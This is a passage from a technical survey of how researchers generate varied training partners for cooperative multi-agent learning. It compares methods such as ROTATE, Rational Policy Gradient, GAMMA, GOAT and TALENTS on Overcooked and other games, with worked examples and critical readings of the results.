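| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 | 83.1 | 50.5 | 36.3 |

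ROTATE came first in every task except Asymmetric Advantages. In that kitchen each cook can make soup alone, so even a hostile partner can't push the score to zero, and a learner trained with one becomes good at working by itself. Where the cooks depend on each other, as in Forced Coordination, training with a hostile partner was the least successful method.

Some of ROTATE's other leads are narrow. For a randomly chosen run and test partner, ROTATE was not clearly more likely than CoMeDi to score higher in Coordination Ring or Forced Coordination. The comparison gave most methods the same number of game steps. ROTATE generated 20 or 30 partners in those steps and CoMeDi only 10, so part of ROTATE's advantage may come from having more partners.

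The researchers did not test ROTATE with people. When paired with proxies that imitate human play, it matched or beat the best alternative in all five kitchens, within the margin of error. CoMeDi did slightly better in two of them but much worse in Asymmetric Advantages, where it earned 43% of the proxies' self-play score and ROTATE earned 70%.

### How much competence to ask for

Higher competence weights made the generated partners easier to work with, and the learner's training score tended to rise. But with held-out partners, medium weights gave the best results in Counter Circuit, Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination. Higher weights were better in the other three tasks.

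A very large weight makes regret almost irrelevant, so the generator produces partners much like those from ordinary self-play. These partners are highly competent, but the learner may already work well with them. The right balance depends on the task, and the designer has to search for it. The chosen pairs (λ₁, λ₂) ranged from (2, 4) in Counter Circuit to (10, 10) in Coordination Ring.

The benchmarks provide weaker evidence than the sabotage game that competence needs to be measured mid-game. Applying the bonus only at the start closed part of the gap to the full method in four of the six tasks. The researchers concluded that a starting bonus was enough to reduce sabotage in these benchmarks, though they expect the full objective to matter more elsewhere.

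Without the store of old partners, scores fell in every task except Asymmetric Advantages, presumably because the learner forgot earlier conventions. The finished store was also useful for training a new learner, which matched the original in three tasks and did worse in the other three.

The researchers inspected the partners from Counter Circuit and found six conventions, including passing onions over the counter, carrying them around clockwise, and receiving onions from a teammate to cook and deliver. They saw no blocking or hoarding. To look for handshakes, they replaced some of each best response's actions with random ones. A partner that required an exact signal should have stopped cooperating after a small disturbance, but the average return fell gradually, from 140.6 with no random actions to 136.0 with 20% and 102.3 with 50%.

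ROTATE's swaps are harder when agents see only part of the game, because a teammate that takes over midway has no memory of what came before. The researchers trained a separate network to estimate the full situation from past observations and gave its estimate to all the agents. In a version of foraging with limited vision, this raised the score from 0.75 to 0.89, compared with 0.70 for CoMeDi.

### Rational Policy Gradient: optimal with somebody

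*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) requires partners to be rational, where a partner b is rational if it is a best response to some teammate a′. Unlike competence, this requires that no other policy could do better than b with a′.

Their first example is in effect the single-round door game with a third action, available only to the partner, that scores −1 whatever the learner does. Suppose the learner always goes left. A partner that minimizes the score takes the third action, and the learner can't improve. But the third action is never a best response, because choosing a door always scores at least 0. The worst rational partner goes right, which gives the learner a reason to try the right-hand door. If they keep adjusting to each other, the only stable outcome is for the learner to choose a door by coin toss, which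 guarantees an average of 0.5 with any rational partner.

The requirement that a partner be optimal with some teammate is difficult to write directly into a training objective, so Lauffer and colleagues give each partner a teammate called a manipulator. In a separate copy of the game, the partner trains to score as highly as possible with its manipulator. The manipulator has the hostile goal, such as a low score when the partner later plays with the learner. It can pursue this goal only by changing its own behaviour, which the partner adapts to.

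The manipulator learns through opponent shaping, a technique in which one agent takes into account how its behaviour will change another agent's learning. Each update works as follows:

1. The program copies the partner.
2. The copy plays with the manipulator and takes one or more learning steps towards a higher return.
3. The updated copy plays with the learner, and the program scores the result against the hostile goal.
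4. The program calculates how a small change in the manipulator would have changed that result, by way of the copy's learning, and adjusts the manipulator accordingly.
5. The real partner takes one ordinary learning step with the manipulator.

In the door game, let the partner go left with probability q and the manipulator with probability p. A learning step of size α changes q to

q′ = q + α · (2p − 1).

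If the learner always goes left, its score with the updated partner is q′, which rises by 2α for each unit increase in p. A manipulator rewarded for a low score therefore lowers p and starts going right. The partner then goes right too, because that now earns it more reward. It becomes an honest right-door partner without ever being rewarded for the learner's failure.

After training, the researchers discard the manipulators. They also let each partner practise a little with the agents it will eventually face, since it might otherwise fail only because those agents were unfamiliar.

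### What the rational partners did

The same device works with several hostile goals. The researchers first used it to train two partners to be incompatible with each other. In Cramped Room, the results were:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatibility training | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Incompatibility training with rational partners | 240 | 240 |

Agents from the first two methods stood in front of the plate dispenser and stopped unfamiliar partners from finishing a dish. The rational partners worked perfectly with each other. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen offers very little real variety.

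Another of their experiments complicates that conclusion. They took a fixed self-play agent that scored 240 with itself in Cramped Room, searched for a rational partner with which it would fail, and found one that cut the score to 4.6. The fixed agent relied on both cooks circulating clockwise, but the new partner went anticlockwise, so this kitchen has at least two incompatible conventions. The rational pair may have scored 240 together because both had learned to adapt. If so, the method had trained good learners but not a varied population.

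In STORM, two agents collect red and green coins and earn a point when they meet and the game draws the same colour from both collections. Rational partners trained for incompatibility specialised in different colours, but when mismatched, they detected the mismatch and collected some of the other colour. CoMeDi's partners drove the cross-play score to zero. The researchers then added a square that took points from both agents while either stood on it. CoMeDi's partners learned to use it against strangers, but the rational partners left it alone.

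They then hid the agents' positions from each other and attacked several trained agents with rational partners. In one attack they searched for the lowest return, and in the other for the highest regret.

| How the attacked agent trained | Score at the end of training | Under the lowest-return attack | Under the highest-regret attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Rational incompatible partners | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
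| Rational partners that minimise return | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Rational partners that maximise regret | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| PAIRED without the rationality condition | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Training with rational partners that maximised regret gave the most robust agent. Without the requirement to be rational, an attacker reduced every agent's score to zero by refusing to collect coins, which revealed nothing about the agents' weaknesses.

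The self-play row also shows how unreliable the search can be. The regret attack found a rational partner with which the agent scored 0.16, so the attack that looked for the lowest return should have found a score of 0.16 or lower, but the lowest score it found was 0.96. A good score under one of these attacks may only mean that the attack failed to find a worse partner.

### Two definitions of an acceptable partner

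A second game from Lauffer and colleagues separates competence from rationality. The learner chooses A or B, and the partner chooses C, D or E.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

A partner that plays D earns 0.9 with a teammate that plays A, so it passes a competence threshold of 0.8. But it is not rational, because C earns more than D whether the teammate plays A or B.

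ROTATE can score a partner that plays D above one that plays C. Suppose the learner plays B and both competence weights are 4. In a one-round game, ROTATE's objective is then twice the regret plus eight times the competence, so D scores 2 × 1.9 + 8 × 0.9 = 11 and C scores 2 × 1 + 8 × 1 = 10. Lauffer and colleagues regard choosing D as sabotage, since the partner gives up some of its own return to hurt strangers. D is harmless by ROTATE's definition because a teammate that plays A does well with it. Training with D also teaches the learner to play A, as training with C does.

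The reverse can also happen in the door game. Suppose a partner always goes right but raises the alarm as soon as the other agent goes left. It earns 10 out of 10 with a right-door teammate, which makes it rational, because a best response only has to do well in the situations that arise with its chosen teammate. But after a single mistake by its teammate, nobody can score with it, so it fails ROTATE's mid-game test. In Rational Policy Gradient, the small amount of practice with other agents should discourage such alarms, but the definition of rationality alone doesn't exclude them.

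The definition has another gap. In Forced Coordination, a teammate that never passes an onion keeps the score at zero whatever its partner does, so every policy, including standing still, is a best response to it. The training method is probably less vulnerable to this problem, because a manipulator that makes every action worthless gives the partner nothing to learn and so can't steer it.

The choice between the two conditions depends on the teammates the learner will meet. A cook that does everything correctly but at half speed is competent, yet would seldom be optimal with anyone. Half-trained partners of roughly this kind were valuable in Fictitious Co-Play, and people are often slow or distracted. Requiring rationality makes more sense when the eventual teammates are well-trained agents. GOAT, another method from 2025, avoids the choice by searching for high-regret partners only among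 those that a model of recorded play can produce.

### What the theorems leave unproved

ROTATE's theorems apply to a partner that maximises the objective exactly, which real training only approximates. The program treats the best response and the mix of situations as fixed during each update, although both change as the partner learns. In Level-Based Foraging, 2 of the 30 partners in the population the researchers inspected ended up doing nothing and scored zero with everyone, despite the competence bonus.

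The regret estimates are also rough, because they depend on a best response that the program trains alongside the partner. In Asymmetric Advantages, estimated regret stayed below zero after the eighth round of the loop, though true regret can't be negative. The researchers attribute this partly to too little training. They also trained new best responses for five Counter Circuit partners, with twice the training. One scored 23.4 points more than the original and another 29.1 points less. The regret that ROTATE found in Counter Circuit typically peaked at 25 to 50 points, so an error of this size could change which partner looks most useful.

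The theorems also do not prove that competent partners produce a better learner, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence for that is experimental, and the results in Counter Circuit show that more competent partners can produce a worse learner. Rational Policy Gradient has no proof that its partners become rational.

Both methods require a lot of computation. ROTATE trains each partner and its best response from scratch, which took 300 million of the 360 million game steps in Level-Based Foraging. Its computation grows only in proportion to the number of partners, unlike that of LIPO or CoMeDi. Rational Policy Gradient has to calculate how one agent's learning affects another's, and these calculations are noisy, so it needs large batches of games. In experiments, incompatibility training took about twice as long as self-play, and adding manipulators roughly tripled that time.

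### Regret that no learner can remove

High regret doesn't always mean that the learner has something to learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two T-shaped mazes. The goal is at the left end of one and the right end of the other, and the learner can't tell which maze it is in. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong end. The best the learner can do is guess, which gives an average reward of 0 and a regret of 1 in each maze.

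Suppose the generator can also make ordinary mazes that give a reward of 0.9 when solved. Their regret can never exceed 0.9, so a generator that maximises regret keeps producing the T-shaped mazes. The agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones, even though doing so would not reduce its reward in the T-shaped ones. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

Left-door and right-door partners create the same problem in the single-round door game. Both are fully competent and rational, so requiring competence and rationality does not exclude them. A learner that tosses a coin has a regret of 0.5 with each, and practice cannot reduce both. A generator that selects only for the highest regret would keep producing these two and ignore a partner with whom the learner has a regret of 0.4 but could eliminate it.

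Beukman and colleagues propose solving the problem in layers. Their method first finds a policy with the lowest worst-case regret. It then fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the worst levels, and trains on the remaining levels to reduce any regret that can still be removed. ROTATE uses a simpler, partial safeguard in which the learner practises equally often with every stored partner. This prevents partners with unavoidable regret from taking up all of its training, but the generator can still waste effort producing more of them.

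The problem is smaller when the learner has time to watch its partner. Over ten rounds, a learner that guesses in the first round and then copies its partner loses only half a point on average with a left-door or right-door partner, so any partner that gives the learner more than half a point of regret is a better target for the generator.

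## Sampling partners from a model of recorded play

ROTATE and Rational Policy Gradient train each partner from scratch, so their training objectives have to include an incentive to cooperate. GAMMA (Liang et al., 2024) instead trains a neural network to imitate recorded play between agents or people, then samples new partners from the network. Producing the recordings still requires training a population of agents or recruiting people, but after that, creating another partner only requires sampling a few random numbers.

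### From recorded games to new partners

The network is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses one player's side of a recorded game into a vector, which is a short list of numbers. Its decoder uses the vector and the game so far to predict the player's next action. A vector of 16 numbers is far too short to list every action, so it tends to hold whatever distinguishes one way of playing from another, such as whether a cook walks clockwise or counterclockwise around the kitchen.

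GAMMA works in four steps:

1. Record many games between members of a population, or between people.
2. Train the encoder and decoder on the recordings.
3. Set the encoder aside. At the start of each training episode, draw a new vector at random, with each number coming from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1).
4. Let the decoder play the episode as the learner's partner, using that vector throughout.

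For step 2, training maximises

E_z [Σ_t log p(a_t | z, h_t)] − β · KL(q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I)).

Here τ is the recorded game, z is the vector, and h_t is what the player had seen and done before step t. The first term is larger when the decoder gives a high probability p to the actions the player really took. The encoder's output, q(z | τ), is a small cloud of possible vectors with a mean μ and a spread σ for each number, and E_z averages over that cloud. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the cloud is from the standard normal distribution N(0, I) used in step 3. For a single number it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. (Papers usually minimise the negative of the whole expression and call that the loss.)

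For simplicity, suppose the vector is a single number and is the decoder's only input. A recorded player went left in all ten rounds of the door game. If the vector carries no information, the decoder gives each move a probability of 0.5, and the first term is 10 · ln 0.5 = −6.9. If the encoder instead puts left-door players around −1 and right-door players around 1, each with a spread of 0.5, the decoder might give each move a probability of 0.95. The first term rises to −0.5 and the divergence is 0.8. With β = 1 the total is −1.3, which is well above −6.9, so the objective is higher when the vector records the player's door.

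If the weight β is too low, the encoder can scatter the recorded games far apart, and a random draw may land in a gap where the decoder has had no training. If β is too high, the encoder gives every game the same distribution, and the vector stops affecting how the partner plays.

### Does sampling beat the population it came from?

Liang and colleagues tested GAMMA with real people in Overcooked and found that it improved the learner whether the recordings came from simulated populations or from people. They also found that simulated populations may miss parts of human play, and a decoder trained on such a population will have the same gaps. They suggested encoding a few human games and drawing most samples from near the resulting vectors, so that human data guides the sampling even when there is too little of it to train a whole model.

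*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* provides a separate check by comparing a learner that trained directly with a population against a GAMMA learner whose model came from the same population. Across three populations and four kitchens, the GAMMA learner scored higher with held-out partners in eight of twelve comparisons. With a Maximum Entropy population in the Open kitchen, direct training scored 437 points and GAMMA scored 682. Three of the four comparisons in which GAMMA scored lower were in a version of Forced Coordination. The fourth was in the Ring kitchen, where GAMMA scored 388 and direct training scored 640, so the model can also fail to reproduce something that was in the population.

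### GOAT: searching the model for difficult partners

GAMMA draws vectors without regard to what the learner finds hard. GOAT, the method that Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) present in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, adds an adversary that chooses the vectors. The decoder is frozen, meaning that its weights no longer change. The adversary is a small network that turns a random vector into another vector, and it learns by trial and error to find partners with high regret. GOAT estimates the regret of learner a with partner b as

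V(b, b) − V(b, a),

with the partner's score alongside its own copy standing in for the score of its best response.

Suppose the learner can so far cook only onion soup, and the model contains three kinds of partner. The scores are invented.

| Partner | With a copy of itself | With the learner | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooks onions | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Cooks tomatoes | 160 | 40 | 120 |
| Stands in a corner | 0 | 30 | −30 |

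In one round, for example, the program might draw a random vector, which the adversary changes into one that decodes to the tomato cook. Two copies of the tomato cook play together and score 160. The tomato cook then plays with the learner and they score 40, so the regret is 120. The adversary's update makes similar vectors more likely next time, while the learner's update raises its score with tomato cooks. Once the learner scores 150 with them, the regret falls to 10, and the adversary gets higher regret by producing onion cooks or some other partner.

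An adversary that only tried to lower the learner's score would choose the partner in the corner, since 30 is less than 40. Chaudhary and colleagues tested this adversary in Multi-Strategy Counter, a kitchen where the cooks can use onions or tomatoes. It stayed mostly in one region of the vector space where partners scored badly, and one of the partners it found stood still in a corner. The regret version moved from region to region as training went on, and its learner did better with a program imitating human play.

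Using the partner's own copy avoids training a best response, but it underrates specialists. A cook that only fetches onions earns nothing with a copy of itself, because neither copy delivers any soup, yet it could do well with a teammate that cooks and serves. GOAT would give this partner a low or negative regret and not select it. The formula also doesn't discourage handshakes, because it measures regret only from the start of the game, so GOAT relies entirely on the frozen decoder for protection against sabotage.

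### What GOAT achieved

Chaudhary and colleagues first tested GOAT on a one-move game played on a table of rows and columns, like the one in the Trajectory Diversity tests. Several separate blocks of the table score points, some more than others. Self-play, Trajectory Diversity and Maximum Entropy Population training settled on only some of the blocks. CoMeDi found them all but chose the lower-scoring ones about as often as most of the higher-scoring ones. GOAT also covered every block, and it favoured the higher-scoring ones. But GOAT's model was trained on eight CoMeDi policies, so CoMeDi had already found the blocks. The experiment is therefore better evidence that GOAT can choose among known conventions than that it can discover new ones.

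They then recruited 40 people online. Each played one round of Overcooked with each of six agents, in random order. In Multi-Strategy Counter, teams with the GOAT learner scored 38% more than teams with the previous best method, GAMMA. In Counter Circuit, GOAT did not differ significantly from GAMMA (p = 0.349) or from Maximum Entropy Population training. The researchers think all three were close to the best possible score there, which would leave GOAT little room to improve.

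The difference in Multi-Strategy Counter is large, but the reported p-values, about 10^−16 against GAMMA and about 10^−180 against CoMeDi, are hard to believe. A study of forty people could hardly produce values this small unless the tests counted repeated measurements from the same person as independent.

Later comparisons make GOAT's lead over GAMMA look less secure. The developers of PIP, a rival method, retrained both for games in which each player sees only the nearby cells. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* gives these average scores:

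| Test | GAMMA | GOAT |
|---|---|---|
| Open kitchen | 163.3 | 165.5 |
| Ring kitchen | 48.5 | 77.3 |
| Counter Circuit with onions and tomatoes | 349.6 | 325.9 |
| Mining game from Melting Pot | 171.3 | 153.1 |
| Open kitchen, learner sees everything | 143.3 | 103.0 |
| Games with 66 people | 355.7 | 370.4 |

GOAT is clearly ahead only in the Ring kitchen. The people in the last row scored slightly higher with GOAT but rated it below GAMMA on all six survey scales, including predictability and adaptability. These tests may not have shown either method at its best. The models for the Open and Ring kitchens learned from 1,728 recorded games, while Chaudhary and colleagues had used 100,000 and warned that the method depends heavily on having enough data.

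### Does freezing the model guarantee valid partners?

Chaudhary and colleagues write that their model is "not capable of simulating self-sabotage or handshaking" by design. Whether the claim about sabotage holds depends on the recordings. Even if it does, not every decoded partner is useful. They acknowledge this, since the frozen model produced the partner in the corner in their own experiment.

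In the kitchens, GOAT's model learned from recordings of Maximum Entropy partners, which were never rewarded for making unfamiliar partners fail. This choice of data protects against sabotage, and freezing the decoder only preserves that protection. If the model were trained on LIPO partners that use handshakes, the decoder, which receives the game so far as input, could learn to sabotage partners who don't give the signal. GOAT's adversary would then search for the vectors that produce this behavior, because their regret is high.

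The model also reproduces ordinary faults in the recorded play. The recordings come from pairs drawn evenly across the population, so they include games between partners with clashing conventions, and the decoder learns to imitate blocked cooks as well as successful ones. Playing with a blocked cook may be useful practice for the learner. Random actions encouraged by the entropy bonus are less useful, but the decoder imitates them too because it cannot distinguish them from conventions.

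The model can't supply a strategy that nobody recorded. If every partner in the population cooks only onions, the adversary is unlikely to find a vector that decodes to a competent tomato cook, however long it searches.

Mixtures of recorded strategies are a harder case, such as a vector halfway between those of a left-door partner and a right-door partner. A decoder that receives only the current round may have to choose a door at random every round, which would make it an incompetent partner. A decoder that also receives its own earlier moves could choose at random once and then keep to that door, since every recorded player that started on the left stayed there. GAMMA's decoder also receives its earlier moves, which should help its mixtures remain competent.

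Chaudhary and colleagues trained a small version of the model on the table game, with four recorded policies and a vector of two numbers. As they moved the vector across its range, the decoder passed from one recorded solution to the next and produced no others. This suggests that decoded partners are competent, but it fits poorly with their explanation that GAMMA succeeds because the model produces new partners by combining recorded strategies. A game with one move offers little to combine. In a kitchen, the model might combine one cook's route with another cook's choice of pot to make a partner that is both new and competent. Training a best response for a sample of decoded cooks and measuring its score would test this directly.

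Even a model trained on good data can fail if the search leaves the region covered by that data. *Play Like Champions* (2026) reports this for an autoencoder trained on StarCraft II games. A search for vectors that would improve a player's result tended to drift into parts of the space with little recorded data, and much of its apparent success seems to have come from that drift. GOAT guards against this with a penalty for moving away from the standard normal distribution and fixed limits on the vectors the adversary can choose.

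Random sampling can run into the same trouble, even without an adversary, if the encoder has left gaps. The PIP researchers found more gaps when the encoder saw only one player's limited view, because different partners could leave similar recordings. They then trained an encoder to match the output of one that saw both players' views, and random draws fell more often in regions the decoder had learned. With this change alone, the average score in the Open kitchen rose from 163.3 to 181.6, a gain not much larger than the margin of error.

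### Grouping partners and recognising them during play

TALENTS, the method in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, uses an autoencoder both to generate partners and to identify what kind of partner the learner has met. The encoder compresses 50 steps of play into eight numbers, and the decoder predicts the next 50 actions. A clustering program then sorts the resulting vectors into the number of groups that separates them best, which was 11 in the Open kitchen.

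During training, the program picks a group, draws a vector near its centre, and lets the decoder play as the partner. Drawing near the centre avoids most of the space between strategies, where mixtures are riskiest. The program also gives the learner the group's number, so the learner can favour different actions with each kind of partner.

With a stranger, the learner has to guess the group. At every step, the program uses a vector from each group to predict the stranger's next action. It then updates the weight w_k of each of the K groups by a rule called fixed share:

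w_k ← (1 − α) · w_k · p_k^η / (Σ_j w_j · p_j^η) + α / K,

where p_k is the probability that group k's prediction gave to the action the stranger took. The learner plays as if the group with the largest weight were correct. The last term gives every group a small share of the weight at each step, so no group's weight ever falls close to zero.

Suppose the right one of two groups gives each of the stranger's actions a probability of 0.8, and the wrong one gives it 0.4. With the paper's settings, η = 0.2 and α = 0.4, the weight of the right group levels off at about 0.55. If the stranger switches to the other strategy after 50 steps, the other group has the larger weight after two more steps, whereas this would take more than 50 steps without the sharing term. In the paper's test, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game, and the version without sharing did not update its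 guess and scored less in the second half.

The fixed-share rule has a mathematical guarantee, but its losses measure only how well each group predicts the partner's actions. Two partners that act almost identically can still need different responses, so the guarantee does not establish the paper's claim that the learner will do no worse with a new partner than the best response to the most similar known strategy.

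In three of the four kitchens, TALENTS outscored both GAMMA and direct training by 7 to about 270 points, whichever population supplied the recordings. The score was 651 with one group, 866 with 11, and 649 with 16.

The researchers also tested three kitchens with 119 people, each of whom played a four-minute game with each of three learners. They slowed all the agents to roughly human speed to make the games playable. People scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with GAMMA or the directly trained learner. They also rated TALENTS above the directly trained learner for trust and how smoothly the team worked.

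Forced Coordination was again the exception. Direct training with the population scored between 50 and 79 there, and TALENTS scored between 34 and 57. The researchers attribute this to the generated partners, many of which were ineffective or uncooperative and gave the learner little reward to learn from. The program made the problem worse by favouring low-scoring partners, which gave the learner even more practice with ineffective ones.

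## Partners built from a short list of parameters

GAMMA's decoder produces a partner from only 16 numbers, but those numbers have no set meaning, so a designer who wants a slow cook or one who prefers tomatoes doesn't know which number to change. Other researchers start from numbers with meanings fixed in advance, such as a probability of cooperating, the value of an onion or a reaction time. Of the ways to generate partners, this is the closest to how *Elite* stored its planets. In the simplest case, the numbers fully specify the partner, but more often they set the conditions under which it trains.

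### Five probabilities

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, generated opponents for 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players earn 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, it earns 2 and the other loses 1. Each player is rewarded only for its own total, so the game tests whether self-interested agents come to cooperate, not how well they work together for a shared reward.

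Each generated opponent remembers only the previous round and is defined by five numbers. The first is the probability that it cooperates in round one, and the other four are the probabilities that it cooperates after each possible outcome of the previous round. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is one setting of these numbers. The table shows it with two other opponents and leaves out the first round, which hardly affects the average.

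| Opponent | After both cooperate | After only the opponent cooperates | After only the learner cooperates | After both defect | Learner's average if it always cooperates | Learner's average if it always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 1.20 |

Suppose the learner always cooperates with A, and let c be the share of rounds in which A cooperates. Then c = 0.9c + 0.6(1 − c), so c is about 0.86 and the learner averages c − (1 − c), or about 0.71. If the learner always defects, c = 0.2c + 0.3(1 − c), so c is about 0.27 and the learner averages 2c, or about 0.55. B differs from A in only one number, which makes it usually forgive a defection, and that is enough to make defecting the best response to B.

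Any five probabilities define an opponent that can play the game, so the generator doesn't have to train opponents or check that they can play. This works because the table of probabilities has only five entries, far fewer than a kitchen game would need.

The learning agents played half their games with randomly drawn opponents of this kind and half with another learning agent, without being told which was which. Weis and colleagues tried two training methods, a standard one and one in which the agent learns to predict the game and simulates 15 rounds ahead before each move. With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. When the researchers removed the random opponents, the learning agents settled on mutual defection. They also did so when the researchers kept the random opponents but told each agent at the start whom it was facing, so variety helped only when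 the agents had to work that out for themselves.

Weis and colleagues explain this in three stages and tested each separately. An agent trained only with random opponents learns to identify its opponent during the game and adapt to it, which makes it exploitable. When they froze such an agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it, steering it into cooperating on unfair terms. They then trained two extorters against each other, and each one's attempts to steer the other pushed both towards cooperation. With the standard training method, the last stage was unstable, and some runs fell back into defection.

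Training against the random pool taught the learning agents to adapt to the opponent they faced, rather than teaching cooperation by example. If all the probabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, always cooperating scores higher than always defecting against only about 7% of opponents in a long game. The learning agents mostly defected against random opponents that did not behave like tit-for-tat.

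### Sampling what a partner wants

Where a table is too large, a designer can instead choose the partner's goals and let training fill in the policy. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* introduced this method in 2023 as hidden-utility self-play. The designer lists game events, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and draws a random weight w_k for each. The partner learns to maximise

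Σ_k w_k · n_k,

where n_k is the number of times event k happens. Its teammate in training maximises the ordinary game score and doesn't know the weights.

Suppose a pair has time for ten onion soups or six tomato soups, with three ingredients in each, and the partner values every soup at 20. These invented weights then give the following totals:

| Weight per onion | Weight per tomato | Ten onion soups | Six tomato soups | Nothing |
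|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 120 | 0 |
| −5 | 0 | 50 | 120 | 0 |
| −8 | 0 | −40 | 120 | 0 |
| −10 | −10 | −100 | −60 | 0 |

Training with the second row's parameters produces the tomato cook that ordinary self-play never finds. Training with the third row's parameters takes another run and produces the same cook, and training with the fourth row's produces a cook that does nothing.

The researchers found many such duplicates. They trained 36 partners with random weights and kept the 18 that differed most in how often each event occurred. These 18 made up half of the population, and Maximum Entropy partners trained on the game score made up the other half. Keeping all 36 random partners lowered the learner's scores in two of three kitchens, and leaving out the Maximum Entropy partners lowered its scores in Counter Circuit.

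The gains were large where partners' preferences mattered. With a hand-written partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, the learner scored 278, while learners from three older methods scored between 16 and 23. In a kitchen with three pots and several kinds of order, people scored 383 with this learner and 317 to 324 with the others. In two of the three onion-only kitchens, where the partners were programs imitating human play, it did about as well as the best older method. The hand-written partners differed from all the training partners, but the event list already covered the kind of preferences they had about onions, tomatoes and dishes.

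The researchers also proved that for any fixed policy, some hidden reward makes it an equilibrium choice. This lemma is weaker than it sounds because a reward of zero for everything satisfies it. Every policy is then equally good, so training with that reward would not lead to any particular one.

### Slow reactions and imprecise perception

In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) argue that made-up preferences push partners into artificial styles. They give every partner the same reward and vary the partners' physical limits, using ranges from research on human reactions and perception.

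| Parameter | Range | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Processing delay | mean of 80–110 ms | The partner sees the game as it was this long ago |
| Mechanical delay | mean of 60–80 ms | An input takes this long to reach the game |
| Recovery period | mean of 120–150 ms | The partner must wait this long between inputs |
| Perceptual sensitivity | 0 to 1 | Sets the smallest noticeable change, at 4.5–8% for tilt and 7–11% for speed |

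The delays vary from moment to moment around each partner's own means, with an occasional long lapse. An input also has to last at least 80 ms. As for perception, a partner in the middle of the sensitivity range notices a change in speed of 9%. If it last registered a speed of 0.5, it goes on seeing 0.5 until the true speed has moved by 0.045. (For slow speeds and for tilt, the researchers adjusted the rule so that partners would not be implausibly sharp-eyed.)

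The task is a version of Lunar Lander, a simple video game in which a player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The partner controls the side thrusters and the learner controls the main engine, so neither can land alone. Each of the 45 partners first learned to fly the whole craft under its own limits. Drawing the four numbers is instant, but each training run took 8 to 12 hours on a processor core.

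Simmons and colleagues tested whether the limits made the partners play more like people. They had 20 people play ten solo games each, then compared the people's play with that of 45 limited and 45 unlimited agents on 22 features. The limited agents were 4.12 from the people on a statistical measure of distance between groups, and the unlimited agents were 7.41 from them. Two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart, so the limited agents were closer to human play but still easy to tell from it.

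Some of this closeness follows directly from the rules. An agent that must hold each input and then wait presses keys more slowly, and several of the 22 features measure key presses. On average, people held the side thrusters for 299 ms, limited agents for 280 ms and unlimited agents for 47 ms. The state of the craft at the end of a game is better evidence because no rule governs it, and the limited agents were closer to people on that measure too.

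The limited agents were less human in other respects. They left both controls alone 31% of the time, while people and unlimited agents did so about 45% of the time. They corrected a tilt in 131 ms, compared with 286 ms for people. The agents' correction time is shorter than their own combined delay of 140 to 190 ms, so they were probably anticipating. The perceptual filter doesn't cover the rate at which the craft is turning, and Simmons and colleagues note that an agent could work out the craft's tilt from that rate. The limited agents also varied much less in skill than people did, with a standard deviation of 50 points in their scores, compared with 211 for people.

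The researchers then trained ten learners with each of four kinds of partner and tested each learner with new partners of all four kinds. One kind came from an adapted version of Fictitious Co-Play, one from a population of 46 agents, and one from pairs that had learned together.

| Learner's training partners | Score with new partners of the same kind | Score with the other three kinds |
|---|---|---|
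| Cognitively limited | 203.4 | 266.6 |
| Population of agents | 277.9 | 242.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 280.1 | 232.6 |
| Trained as a pair | 242.7 | 222.7 |

Only the learners trained with limited partners did better with unfamiliar kinds of partner than with the kind they trained with. Limited partners were the hardest for every learner, so these learners had the lowest score to improve on, which makes the result less impressive. When Simmons and colleagues compared learners two at a time on partners unfamiliar to both, those trained with limited partners were level with Fictitious Co-Play and the population method, and 27.5 points ahead of the pair-trained agents.

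The limited partners, each built from four parameters, varied much more in difficulty than the other kinds of partner. For every kind of learner, scores with the 15 limited test partners had a standard deviation above 100 points, compared with 7 to 29 points for the other kinds of partner. This wider range has not so far produced a better learner.

Whether these learners work better with people is unknown. Simmons and colleagues have planned a study in which 100 people will each play 20 games with every kind of learner, partly to check whether scores with artificial partners predict scores with people. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

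### Partners that know only some conventions

The partners so far have fixed habits, apart from the learning agents in the prisoner's dilemma. A real teammate may have a habit but be willing to change it. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) generates partners that can adapt, but only within a capability set, the list of conventions a partner can follow. This set is the parameter that varies between partners.

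1. Train 30 or 40 agents by self-play with different random seeds.
2. Pair them all with one another, and group agents that score well with the same teammates. Each group counts as one convention.
3. For each new partner, draw a capability set with at least two conventions but not all of them.
4. Train the partner as a best response to agents from those groups only.
5. Train the learner with the original agents and the limited partners together.

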